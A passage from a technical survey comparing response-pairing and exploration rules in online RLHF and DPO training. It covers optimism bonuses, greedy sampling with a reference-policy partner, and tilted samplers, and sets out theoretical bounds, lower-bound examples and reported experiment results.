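
The reported gains over the same training without a bonus are small. On AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, XPO won 29.4% of comparisons and iterative DPO 27.3%, but Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can move such scores by 3 to 4 points. SELM reached 24.3% against 22.2% with one base model and 34.7% against 33.2% with another. With the first of those models, VPO's best round scored 22.5%, 0.3 points above the best round of iterative DPO. These experiments give weak evidence for the bonus and none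 for pairing with the reference policy, since XPO and SELM did not use that pairing when they trained language models.

The theoretical guarantees differ more. For XPO, Xie and colleagues prove that the best policy's shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most about

$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out smaller factors. Here $R$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The coverability $C$ measures how well a single distribution could cover the responses of all the candidates, and it is at most 2 when there are only two responses. The bound has no term that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. VPO's bound does have one. It assumes a linear reward whose weight vector has length at most $B$, and it contains the factor $e^{2B + B/\beta}$, which is about 163,000 for $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Large factors in a bound can come from a loose proof, but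 Li and Yan found examples where the methods really are this slow.

### Is the bonus optimistic at all?

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* raises a more basic objection. It proves that, with the usual KL penalty, training with the bonus $J^*(r)$ leads to the same set of policies as training without it, again because of the undetectable constant.

The calibration condition closes this loophole. Cen and colleagues include it, and Zhang and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting the reward of a response from the reference policy. The objection therefore applies to the bare bonus but not to the losses that VPO, XPO and SELM minimise, which the paper treats as special cases of its framework. The objection is more serious for penalties other than the usual KL divergence. With several of them, the bare bonus favours responses that the reference policy already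 produces often, so it pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

The paper proposes its own test for optimism: a bonus should raise a response's probability less if earlier policies have written that response more often. Several simple bonuses pass, such as the average of $-\pi(y\mid x)$ or of $1/\pi(y\mid x)$ over the reference policy's responses. The method applies the bonus only to losing responses, to avoid lowering the probability of winners. It also uses the reference policy as a stand-in for all earlier policies, which becomes less accurate over time. After several rounds, the current policy may constantly write a response that the reference policy seldom wrote, and that response would still count as unexplored under the test.

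The paper also reran the earlier methods under equal conditions. These are the win rates against the base model, in percent, on held-out chat prompts:

| Bonus | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| SELM | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| XPO | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| VPO | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| The paper's three bonuses | 74.3 to 75.0 | 79.7 to 81.0 |

The new bonuses beat training without a bonus by one to three points on both models, which none of the 2024 methods clearly does. They helped more on hard mathematics, where the researchers trained on 12,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed to solve in two attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the models trained with a bonus solved about 62% of the problems in three test sets on average, compared with 57% for the model trained with DPO alone. This fits the theory, since exploration should matter most when the current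 policy rarely writes good responses. However, both responses come from the current policy in the paper's standard loop, so its chat results compare bonuses and don't test different ways of pairing responses.

### The optimistic policy against itself

Li and Yan study the choice of partner in a much simpler setting, with no prompts and a small set of responses, each with its own unknown reward. They consider pairing the optimistic policy with itself, a fixed policy or its predecessor.

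Their first example pairs the policy with itself, as VPO does. One response is good, with a reward of 1, and two are bad, with rewards of 0. The reference policy and the first policy generate all three equally often. The calibration policy generates the good response more than half the time.

With probability 4/9, the first pair contains only bad responses, and its label gives information only about the gap between them. The optimistic fit then chooses rewards that let some policy beat the calibration policy by as much as possible. Because the calibration policy mostly writes the good response, the fit gives that response the lowest possible reward and at least one of the bad responses the highest. If the maximum reward is 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the next policy writes the good response at most once in 22,000 responses.

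The next pair will therefore almost certainly contain two bad responses again. More labels on such pairs can show that the bad responses are equally good, but not that both are worse than the good one. The gap between each bad response and the good one stays as uncertain as before. An optimistic policy favors the bad responses because of this uncertainty, so it keeps writing them and the judge keeps comparing them with each other.

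Li and Yan prove that this can go on for a very long time. If $R/\beta$ is at least 3, then with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least ½ below the optimum in every round after the first, up to round

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{R/\beta}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 11,000 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the probability that the good response has never appeared is still at least 41%. No choice of $\alpha$ helps, because the fit favours the same extreme rewards however small the bonus is. The exponential factor in VPO's guarantee therefore reflects a weakness of the method itself.

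The example depends on a calibration policy that happens to favour the best response. The bonus lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses, so it steers the optimistic policy away from the best one. This would do little harm if the judge soon compared that response with the others, but such a comparison is very unlikely when both responses in a pair are drawn from the current policy. The example also assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated. A real reward model might learn about the best response from features that response shares with a bad one, and the policy might then recover sooner.

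Cen and colleagues tested VPO on a similar problem with ten responses and found that it did slightly worse than plain maximum likelihood for the first 100 rounds and better in the long run. But they set $\beta = 1$ with rewards between 0 and 1. At that setting, a policy never puts nearly all its probability on one response, so it keeps producing varied pairs by chance. We therefore can't infer from this result how VPO would behave at the much smaller $\beta$ common for language models.

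### A fixed reference policy as the partner

One fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy. The bonus favours responses whose advantage over that policy is uncertain, and the labels would then measure that advantage. XPO's theoretical rule does this, with the reference policy as the calibration policy. This rule solves the first example because the good response now appears in more than half the pairs.

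Li and Yan's second example shows how this rule can fail. A poor response has a reward of 0, the best response has $R$, and the second-best has $R - 2$. The reference policy produces each of the two good responses with probability $1/\kappa$ and the poor one the rest of the time, so a large $\kappa$ means a weak reference policy.

Take $R = 10$. The optimistic policy soon learns to avoid the poor response, and its remaining task is to tell the two good ones apart. If their partner is nearly always the poor response, the labels barely separate them:

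| Comparison | How often the better response wins |
|---|---|
| Best against poor | 99.995% |
| Second-best against poor | 99.97% |
| Best against second-best | 88% |

On average, the second-best response loses to the poor one once in about 3,000 comparisons, and the best response loses to it once in about 22,000. The developers would need many thousands of labels to notice this difference. If the judge compared the two good responses directly ten times, the better one would have a 99.6% chance of winning at least six.

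As long as the policy's response has won every comparison with the poor one, the optimistic fit gives both good responses the maximum reward, and the policy produces them equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would produce the best one almost every time, and the mistake lowers the objective by about 0.9. If $\kappa$ is 10,000, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that a good response beats the poor one in all of the first 1,000 labels.

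The formal result is weaker than this calculation. It holds for every $\beta$ up to 1, provided $\kappa$ is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. With probability at least 1/64, the policy stays at least 0.01 below the optimum in every round after the first, up to round

$$\min\{\kappa,\ e^{R}/2\}.$$

The result covers only as many rounds as the smaller of these two numbers. With $R = 10$, the second is about 11,000, but a reference policy that writes each good response 5% of the time has a $\kappa$ of 20, so the result covers just 20 rounds. The failure occurs only when the range of rewards is wide and the reference policy almost never writes a good response. If either condition is missing, the case for using the reference policy as a partner is much stronger.

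The example is also relevant to the factor $e^{2R}$ in XPO's guarantee. Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. But the developers choose which responses to compare, and two good responses can have similar rewards even when the full range is wide.

### The previous policy as the partner

A better partner should be good enough to win some comparisons, and it should be the policy against which the bonus measures the possible advantage. Li and Yan get both by letting the calibration policy change from round to round. Their algorithm starts from two initial policies, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, and round $t$ runs as follows:

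1. Draw one response from the previous policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, and one from the current policy, $\pi_t$.
2. Ask the judge which is better, and add the label to the data.
3. Fit a new reward by maximum likelihood plus the bonus, with $\pi_t$ as the calibration policy.
4. Make $\pi_{t+1}$ the optimal policy for this reward.

In the next round, the judge compares $\pi_{t+1}$ with $\pi_t$. Step 3 chose $\pi_{t+1}$ for its possible advantage over $\pi_t$, so the new labels directly test whether that advantage is real.

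Under this rule, learning does not get stuck in either example. In the first, suppose the current policy writes only the two bad responses. The bonus now measures advantage over those responses, so the fit gives the good response the maximum reward, and the next policy writes it almost every time. When the judge compares it with a bad response, it wins 73% of the time. If the guess had been wrong and this response were worse than the others, the same comparisons would have shown it. In the second example, the next partner is a policy that writes the two good responses equally often, so whichever one the new policy prefers, about half of the pairs will compare it with the other.

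Li and Yan prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\Big(\tau + \kappa^{\beta}\,T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}\Big)\times\text{a polynomial in } A,\ R \text{ and } \log T,$$

where $A$ is the number of possible responses. Here $\kappa$ and $\tau$ describe how far the reference policy disagrees with the judge. Whenever one response's odds of beating another are at least $\tau$ to 1, the reference policy must write the better one at least $1/\kappa$ times as often as the worse one. A weak reference policy does little damage when $\beta$ is small. With $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\kappa^\beta$ is only 2.5.

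The drawback is a slower rate in $T$. VPO's total shortfall grows like $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by its exponential factor, while Li and Yan's grows with an exponent of 0.52 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.67 for $\beta = 1$. Halving their average shortfall per round takes 4.3 times as many rounds in the first case and eight times as many in the second. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without the exponential factors must have a slower rate, and they leave open whether theirs is the best possible.

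This guarantee also covers the partner. Each policy is the current policy in one round and the partner in the next, so the total shortfall of all responses users see is at most about twice the bound, plus the first partner's shortfall. The main theorem of Xiong and colleagues gives no such guarantee for their exploring policy, and a weak reference policy that supplies half of the responses in every round has no such guarantee either.

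The main limit of Li and Yan's upper bound is that it is polynomial in the number of responses, $A$, which is fine for three responses but useless for a language model. Even ten-word answers from a vocabulary of 1,000 words give $10^{30}$ possible responses. XPO's bound scales much better because it depends on coverability and the logarithm of the number of policies. Li and Yan's analysis also has no prompts, so it cannot show how learning about one prompt helps with another, and they ran no experiments. Their examples are good evidence of how pairing rules fail, but their upper bound is far from a guarantee for language models.

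### Successive policies with prompts and other penalties

*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* fills part of this gap. It also compares each policy with its predecessor, but it allows prompts and reward models that generalise across responses. Its penalty can be any of a family of distance measures between distributions, including the usual KL divergence and forward KL, which swaps the two distributions.

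The method again estimates uncertainty explicitly. It fits the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood, then gives each response a bonus equal to the average uncertainty in the reward gap between that response and one drawn from the current policy. For a linear reward, the elliptical norm bounds this uncertainty. So here too the next policy is compared with the current one, and the next round's labels reduce the uncertainty that the bonus rewarded.

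The total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of $T$. To prove this, the paper shows that if the optimistic reward is at least as high as the true one, a policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the reward error. The error after $t$ rounds shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$, so its square shrinks like $1/t$, and summing over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T$. The bound is also proportional to $1/\beta$ and to a constant that depends on the penalty. This constant is 1 for the usual KL divergence. For forward KL, it is the largest ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's, which can be enormous.

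These results seem to conflict with Li and Yan's conjecture, since the bound has a fast rate and no exponential factor in $1/\beta$. But the paper assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even the best response beats the worst at most about 73% of the time, and no comparison has a near-certain winner. If the conjecture is right, it must apply only to wider reward ranges, like the one in the second example. The paper also assumes a finite set of candidate rewards that includes the true one.

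Computing the bonus requires a search over pairs of reward functions in every round, which the paper acknowledges can be demanding. It proposes a second algorithm that replaces this search with a signal based on the derivative of the penalty function, and proves that the final policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/T$. Li and Yan's bonus needs no such search because the optimism is built into the loss, so their pairing rule would be easier to add to an existing DPO pipeline. The pipeline would only need to keep the previous round's model and sample one response from it.

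The rule would probably help less in a short training run. With three rounds, as in the XPO and SELM experiments, the first partner would be the starting model, so only the last two rounds could differ from a rule that always uses the reference policy. The rule would probably also help less if the bonus were close to zero, because successive policies would then differ only by what the latest labels changed. When the labels change little, the pairs are nearly the same as two draws from one policy.

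## The case that a reference model is a good enough partner

Every design so far explores deliberately, with a separate exploring policy or with a bonus in the loss. A simpler rule is to draw one response from the exploiting policy and the other from the reference policy, with no bonus and no estimate of uncertainty. XPO's theoretical algorithm uses the same pair but trains the policy with an optimistic loss. The simpler rule adds almost nothing to a DPO pipeline, which already includes the reference policy because the loss uses its probabilities. Since the reference policy never changes, it can generate its half of the responses before training starts.

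The reference policy also keeps the variety that training removes from the exploiting policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often. Suppose a few unlucky labels make C's fitted reward 1 lower than the other two. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exploiting policy then writes C about once in 44,000 responses. If both responses came from this policy, C would appear about once in 22,000 rounds, and the mistake could last a very long time. The reference policy still writes C in a third of the rounds, so a few dozen more labels would probably correct the mistake.

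### When earlier data cover the difference

Xiong and colleagues recommend pairing with the reference policy for developers who already have a large and varied set of comparisons, and with the exploring policy for those who don't. They call the first version Hybrid GSHF because it combines old labels with new ones.

Their argument splits the exploiting policy's shortfall into two errors, both measured against the reference policy. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights of the features, $\hat\theta$ the fitted weights, and $\phi(\pi)$ the average features of a policy's responses. Then

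$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^1) \;\le\; \langle \theta^* - \hat\theta,\ \phi(\pi^*) - \phi(\pi_{\text{ref}})\rangle + \langle \hat\theta - \theta^*,\ \phi(\pi^1) - \phi(\pi_{\text{ref}})\rangle.$$

The second term is the error in the reward gap between the exploiting policy and the reference policy. The new labels measure exactly this gap, so the error can't stay large for many rounds. The first term involves the optimal policy, which the developers can't sample from, so the old data have to keep it small. With high probability, at least one round's exploiting policy has a shortfall of no more than about

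$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\gamma^2 m}} + w\,\big\|\phi(\pi^*) - \phi(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $m$ is the number of labels per round and $V$ includes both old and new pairs.

The coverage assumption is that the old data make this norm small, and that the old dataset is about as large as the new one. If the two datasets grow together, the second term shrinks like one over the square root of their size. Xiong and colleagues consider this realistic. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

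In the earlier two-feature example, the developers had 99 labels on citing sources and none on worked examples. If the optimal policy differed from the reference policy only in how often it cited sources, the norm would be at most 0.1 and the reference policy would be a good partner. But if the optimal policy always gave a worked example and the reference policy did so 10% of the time, the norm would be 0.9. With $w = 3$, the second term would then be 2.7, which is too large to be useful.

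Xiong and colleagues expect the new labels to help here, because the pairs come closer to comparing the optimal policy with the reference policy as the exploiting policy improves. This assumes that the exploiting policy is already moving in the right direction. But chance differences between the responses also help, even though neither policy is designed to explore. If both policies give a worked example 10% of the time, 18% of pairs contain exactly one response with a worked example. After 100 pairs, the uncertainty about worked examples would fall from 1 to about 0.23.

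### An early experiment with Hybrid GSHF

Xiong and colleagues tested Hybrid GSHF on a 3-billion-parameter model, small by current standards. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and measured results by its score on held-out prompts, called the gold reward. Hybrid GSHF used 25,000 offline pairs and 52,000 online pairs collected over three rounds. Offline DPO used the same total number of labels, all offline.

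Hybrid GSHF reached a gold reward of 2.67 and offline DPO reached 2.15. When GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts, it preferred Hybrid GSHF on 42 and DPO on 13, with 45 ties. On prompts from a different dataset, the gold reward was 2.46 for Hybrid GSHF and 1.71 for DPO.

The experiment tests the value of online data, not the choice of partner. No run used the same number of online labels, 52,000, on pairs with a different second response, and a comparison of partners came only in later work. Even the value of new labels is less clear than the main comparison suggests. Another method in the same experiment trained a reward model on offline labels and used it to label fresh responses from the policy. It scored 2.59, achieving most of Hybrid GSHF's gain over offline DPO without any new labels from the judge during training.

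### Why greedy sampling can work

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case, because they don't assume that earlier data cover anything. Their algorithm, greedy sampling, starts with the reference policy as the exploiting policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one response from the exploiting policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask the judge which is better.
3. Fit a reward to all labels by maximum likelihood.
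4. Make the optimal policy for this reward the next exploiting policy.

The method is greedy because it uses the fitted reward as it stands. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler who always pulls the arm with the best average so far may abandon the best arm forever after one unlucky pull. The KL penalty changes this, because the optimal policy for any reward keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can generate.

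Wu and colleagues put limits on that probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any reward function, the optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

This follows from the formula for the optimal policy, where the ratio equals $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Both the numerator and $Z(x)$ lie between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$.

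The upper limit makes the reference policy a useful explorer, because a response can be common under the optimal policy only if the reference policy generates it at least occasionally. With $\beta = 1$, a response that the optimal policy generates half the time must make up at least 18% of the reference policy's responses, so the reference policy will soon supply it regardless of what the exploiting policy has learned so far. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the limit guarantees only that the reference policy generates it at least about once in 44,000 responses.

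The proof uses this limit to bound the total shortfall. The exploiting policy is optimal for the fitted reward, so a small error in that reward causes only a second-order loss. The shortfall is at most $1/\beta$ times the squared reward error, averaged over responses from an intermediate policy that is optimal for a reward between the fitted and the true one.

Since adding a constant to the reward changes nothing, the proof can subtract the average error on the reference policy's responses. This leaves the error in the reward gap between a response from the intermediate policy and one from the reference policy. The labels measure the same kind of gap, but with the first response drawn from the exploiting policy. Applying the ratio limit to both policies shows that the intermediate policy's probability for any response is at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the exploiting policy's. The squared error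 on pairs from the intermediate and reference policies is therefore at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the squared error on the labeled pairs. Summed over $T$ rounds, this error grows like $\log T$, as in the earlier proof of a logarithmic bound.

The theorem puts the total shortfall at no more than a constant times

$$e^{1/\beta}\, d_E \,\log(NT/\delta).$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate rewards, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $d_E$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new pairs can still reveal errors that earlier pairs did not. Up to logarithmic factors, halving the permitted error takes about twice as many labels, whereas under the bound for Online GSHF it takes four times as many.

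The result also holds for judges with circular preferences, and the partner is still the reference policy. Ye and colleagues used an exploring policy for this case and proved only the slower rate.

### The simulations

Wu and colleagues checked the theory on a small linear model with six possible responses and $\beta = 1$. With Bradley-Terry labels, they compared greedy sampling with methods that add an uncertainty bonus to the fitted reward. With the more general preference model, they found the exploring policy of Ye and colleagues too hard to compute, so they instead drew several responses from the exploiting policy and used the best one as the partner. All the methods learned at about the same rate, though greedy sampling's total shortfall ended slightly higher than the others'. Greedy sampling also converged when $\beta$ was 1/2 and 1/3.

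These settings favour greedy sampling. If the reference policy writes six responses equally often and $\beta = 1$, no exploiting policy can write any of them less than 6% of the time, so random sampling alone provides plenty of exploration. The Bradley-Terry simulations also don't compare partners, because the optimistic methods drew their second response from the reference policy too. The simulations show that a bonus adds little when $\beta$ is large, as the theory predicts.

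### Is the reference policy special?

The ratio limit holds for the optimal policy of every reward. The same argument would therefore work if the second response came from the exploiting policy instead of the reference policy, with a further factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The reference policy is the better partner in this analysis, but the logarithmic rate doesn't depend on it.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a related result in which all the compared responses come from the current policy. The usual shortfall depends on the policy's whole distribution, but Kang measures only the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. A reward model can rank the best response first long before it gets all the other probabilities right.

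On this measure, the expected total loss of greedy learning stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. When learning uses a fixed set of pairs from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of pairs.

Kang assumes that, under every candidate reward, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This is a strong assumption for language models, because two paraphrases of the best answer may be equally good. The theorem also doesn't show that the limit is small. Kang relies on a similar ratio between policies, which again grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. And developers can't rank every possible response, so they still need a policy that writes good ones. The result helps explain why greedy training can identify good responses quickly, but it gives no reason to prefer the reference policy as the partner.

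### A logarithmic bound with an exponential factor

The main weakness of greedy sampling's guarantee is the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. It is only 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. Such small values of $\beta$ are common. Li and Yan cite best values of around 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, though its rewards may be on a different scale.

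With rewards between 0 and 1, an exploiting policy can lose at most 1 in reward and 1 in KL penalty per round, so its total shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most $2T$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound would give no information for the first 11,000 rounds even if all its other factors were 1. The detailed proof in the appendix has an even larger factor, $(4/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$, which is about 53 billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

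Wu and colleagues acknowledge that greedy sampling pays an exponential factor that optimistic methods avoid, and they leave open whether it is necessary. A simple example suggests that some such factor is. Take one prompt with two responses, with rewards of 0 and 1, and let $\beta = 0.1$. As in the two-response example of Xie and colleagues, the labels reveal nothing until the better response appears, so suppose the exploiting policy stays equal to the reference policy until then. The cost of waiting depends on how often the reference policy writes the better response:

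| Reference policy writes it | Optimal policy writes it | Average wait in rounds | Shortfall per round | Average total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 1% | 99.5% | 50 | 0.53 | 27 |
| 0.01% | 69% | 5,000 | 0.12 | 580 |
| 0.0001% | 2% | 500,000 | 0.002 | 1,090 |

A rarer response takes longer to find, but the KL penalty also makes it less valuable, because the optimal policy writes it less often. The total therefore levels off at about 1,100, however rare the better response is. The KL penalty protects greedy sampling in this sense. But for small $\beta$, the ceiling is about $\tfrac12\beta e^{1/\beta}$, which is about $5\times10^{19}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. At $\beta = 1$, the average loss from waiting is always less than 1.

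### Do the exponential lower bounds apply?

The lower bounds in the previous section show that some methods can stay far from the optimum for exponentially many rounds. This is compatible with a total that grows only with $\log T$, because a logarithmic bound limits how the total grows after a long time. If the bound's constant is $e^{1/\beta}$, the policy can perform badly for roughly $e^{1/\beta}$ rounds without violating it.

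Li and Yan's two lower bounds don't apply to greedy sampling, because both require a positive bonus weight $\alpha$ and greedy sampling has no optimism bonus. In their first example, the bonus drives down the good response's reward. With $\alpha = 0$, labels on bad responses alone leave that reward undetermined. Greedy sampling also has a different partner, which produces the good response a third of the time. The example therefore gives no reason to doubt greedy sampling.

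Their second result, which uses the reference policy as the partner, also doesn't formally apply when $\alpha = 0$, and it needs rewards that span at least 2, a wider range than Wu and colleagues assume. However, the danger would remain without the bonus, because once both good responses have won all their comparisons with the poor one, plain maximum likelihood also gives both the highest possible reward. Extending greedy sampling's bound to rewards between 0 and 10 would raise its exponential factor to at least $e^{10/\beta}$, so the bound would allow the delays in that example too.

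The most relevant lower bound comes from Xie and colleagues, because it concerns online DPO with no bonus. Both responses in their result come from the current policy, but drawing one from the reference policy would not help, because in their example the reference policy almost never generates the better response. As long as that response has not appeared and the exploiting policy equals the reference policy, the two pairing rules are identical, so greedy sampling with a reference partner can get stuck in the same way.

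The lower bound guarantees a shortfall of at least 1/8 per round, with constant probability, for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the total shortfall is at least about 17,000, while the bound for greedy sampling contains a factor of about $3\times10^{43}$. The two results are compatible, but for small $\beta$ the lower bound is more informative about the early rounds.

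This example counts against omitting the bonus, not against using the reference policy as a partner, because XPO keeps the same partner and solves the problem by adding a bonus. Li and Yan's second example does count against the partner.

### When the reference model is enough

The case for greedy sampling is strong when $\beta$ is large relative to the range of rewards. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, any response that the optimal policy produces often is also one that the reference policy produces fairly often, so an exploration bonus would help little.

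A reference model can also work well as the partner when $\beta$ is small, provided it already writes good responses fairly often. The ratio limit is a worst case. If the reference policy writes a response 1% of the time, no policy can write it more than 100 times as often, even if $e^{1/\beta}$ is $5\times10^{21}$. For a language model, the relevant rate is how often it writes a kind of response, such as an answer with a worked example, because a reward model can generalise between answers that share a feature. The logarithmic theorem gives no useful number of labels in this case, but the coverage theorem of Xiong and colleagues might, since it has no factor that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

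Deliberate exploration has the stronger case when $\beta$ is small and the reference policy almost never produces the responses that are likely under the optimal policy. The earlier experiments with exploration bonuses are consistent with this, since the bonuses helped more on hard mathematics than in chat, where the starting model presumably produced many acceptable answers.

Before training, developers can partly check whether the reference model is a good enough partner by sampling it many times per prompt and having the judge look for good answers. If good answers are common, there is little reason to add exploration. If they are rare, developers can't tell from this check whether a prompt has no better answer or has one that the reference model almost never writes.

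Even where greedy sampling learns quickly, its bound covers only the exploiting policy's shortfall. If real users judge the pairs, half of the responses they read still come from the original model, even in the last round. In the table's second row, those responses would each fall short by 0.53 on average, and their total shortfall would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

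## Tilting the two responses in opposite directions

The main pairing rules so far all take at least one response directly from the current policy. Another family of designs adjusts both responses, tilting one towards responses that score highly under the current policy and the other away from them. These designs are meant to help optimisation more than exploration. Even if the judge had compared every pair of responses many times, DPO would still need many gradient steps to turn those labels into a policy, and the choice of pairs affects how much each step improves the policy.

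The current policy $\pi$ has the implicit reward $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Tilting up multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\hat r}$, and tilting down multiplies it by $e^{-\hat r}$.

### The weight that corrects a DPO step

For a given pair, let $z^*$ be the true reward gap and $z$ the gap in implicit reward. Averaged over the judge's possible answers, the push that DPO gives to $z$ is proportional to

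$$\sigma(z^*) - \sigma(z),$$

which is the error in the predicted win rate. What matters for the policy is the error in the gap itself, $z^* - z$. If the model puts the gap at 0 and it is really 1, the win rate is off by 0.23. If the model puts it at 5 and it is really 6, the win rate is off by only 0.004, so the same mistake gets a correction 55 times weaker.

For small errors, the push is about $\sigma'(z)(z^* - z)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. Drawing each pair with a frequency proportional to one over the slope would cancel this factor. The slope is $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, so the ideal weight is

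$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = (1+e^{-z})(1+e^{z}) = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

It equals 4 for a gap of 0 and about 150 for a gap of 5.

This weight is easy to sample from because each of its terms factors across the two responses. Since $z = \hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)$, the term $e^z$ equals $e^{\hat r(y_1)} e^{-\hat r(y_2)}$, so one can draw the first response from a distribution tilted toward high $\hat r$ and the second, independently, from one tilted toward low $\hat r$. For $e^{-z}$, the two tilts are swapped. The 2 does not depend on $z$, so for that term one draws both responses from the untilted distribution.

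### How much faster training becomes

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) tests this idea in a small model with one prompt, a short list of responses and one adjustable parameter per response. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, training starts from the reference policy, and each step uses the exact gradient, as if the judge had compared every pair infinitely often. The paper compares three samplers. The uniform sampler draws both responses uniformly from the list, Mix-R adds pairs tilted by the true reward, and Mix-P adds pairs tilted by the implicit reward. Mix-R is only a theoretical benchmark, because developers who knew the true reward would not need labels.

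After $T$ steps, the error in the reward gap of any pair is at most:

| Sampler | Bound | $T=1$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $0.588^T$ | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Mix-R | $0.5^{2^T-1}$ | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.0000000005 |
| Mix-P | $0.611^{2^T-1}$ | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.0000002 |

The uniform bound takes 29 steps to get as low as the Mix-P bound does in five. With the ideal weights and a suitable learning rate, each step removes the first-order error and leaves at most 0.611 times the square of the previous error. The constant 0.611 is the largest second derivative of the logistic function, 0.097, divided by the smallest slope that can occur during training, 0.159.

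With only two responses, Mix-P is Newton's method for finding the gap at which the predicted win rate matches the judge's. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the implicit gap starts at 0. Uniform sampling and Mix-P both cut the error to 0.076 in one step. After three steps, the error is 0.003 with uniform sampling and less than a millionth with Mix-P.

A higher learning rate would help uniform sampling in this case because there is only one gap to learn. With more responses, the slope differs between pairs, and no single learning rate suits them all. Shi, Zhou and Du prove this for three responses with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1. At any learning rate up to twice theirs, uniform sampling shrinks the error by only a roughly constant factor per step from some starting points.

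In this setting, a sampler only determines how much each pair counts in the loss, so developers could get the same speed by drawing pairs uniformly and multiplying each pair's loss by $2 + e^z + e^{-z}$. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) studies a similar model trained on one pair at a time. The learning rate there should be inversely proportional to the slope, so it contains the same factor.

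The theorems therefore measure convergence in gradient steps, not labels. Shi, Zhou and Du also analyse noisy gradients, provided the noise is at most 1/576 on their scale. Mix-R and a modified Mix-P then bring the typical error below 14 times the noise level within a few steps. They prove no matching guarantee for uniform sampling with noise. Even with only two possible responses, reducing the noise to 1/576 would take hundreds of thousands of labels per step. The modified Mix-P discards some pairs with an implicit gap above 1, because the true gap cannot be that large and the weight would magnify the mistake.

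### A version for language models

Uniform sampling over all possible texts would produce gibberish. Shi, Zhou and Du show that a policy's shortfall is at most the average gap error on pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. Errors on texts that neither policy writes do little harm, so they replace the uniform distribution with $\pi^{2\beta}$, a power of the current policy. Tilting it both ways and taking out the common exponent $2\beta$ gives the practical pair:

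$$y_1 \sim \pi^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}, \qquad y_2 \sim \pi^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2},$$

up to normalisation. The remaining pairs take both responses from $\pi$.

The exponent $2\beta$ now sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. In theory, $\beta = 0.1$ requires a temperature of 5, at which a language model writes almost random text. Shi, Zhou and Du used 0.7 in their experiments.

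Replacing the uniform distribution also eliminates the fast rate. In the small model, the size of each response's correction is proportional to how often the untilted distribution produces that response. If that distribution is uneven, no single learning rate removes the first-order error for every response, and errors on rare responses shrink slowly.

The share of tilted pairs is also an approximation. For a typical reward gap $g$, the formula sets the ratio of plain to tilted pairs at $2 : (e^{g} + e^{-g})$. Shi, Zhou and Du assumed gaps of 4 and 1 for their two datasets, so about 96% and 61% of pairs should be tilted, but they used 70% and 100%. Using no plain pairs fits poorly with their own simulations on 20 responses, where the tilted pairs mattered more than the plain ones but gave no stable advantage alone.

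### Mixing the models token by token

Sampling exactly from a product such as $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$ would require a sum over all possible responses. Logit mixing avoids this. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. For each possible next token it computes a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Multiplying powers of two models' probabilities therefore amounts to adding multiples of their logits:

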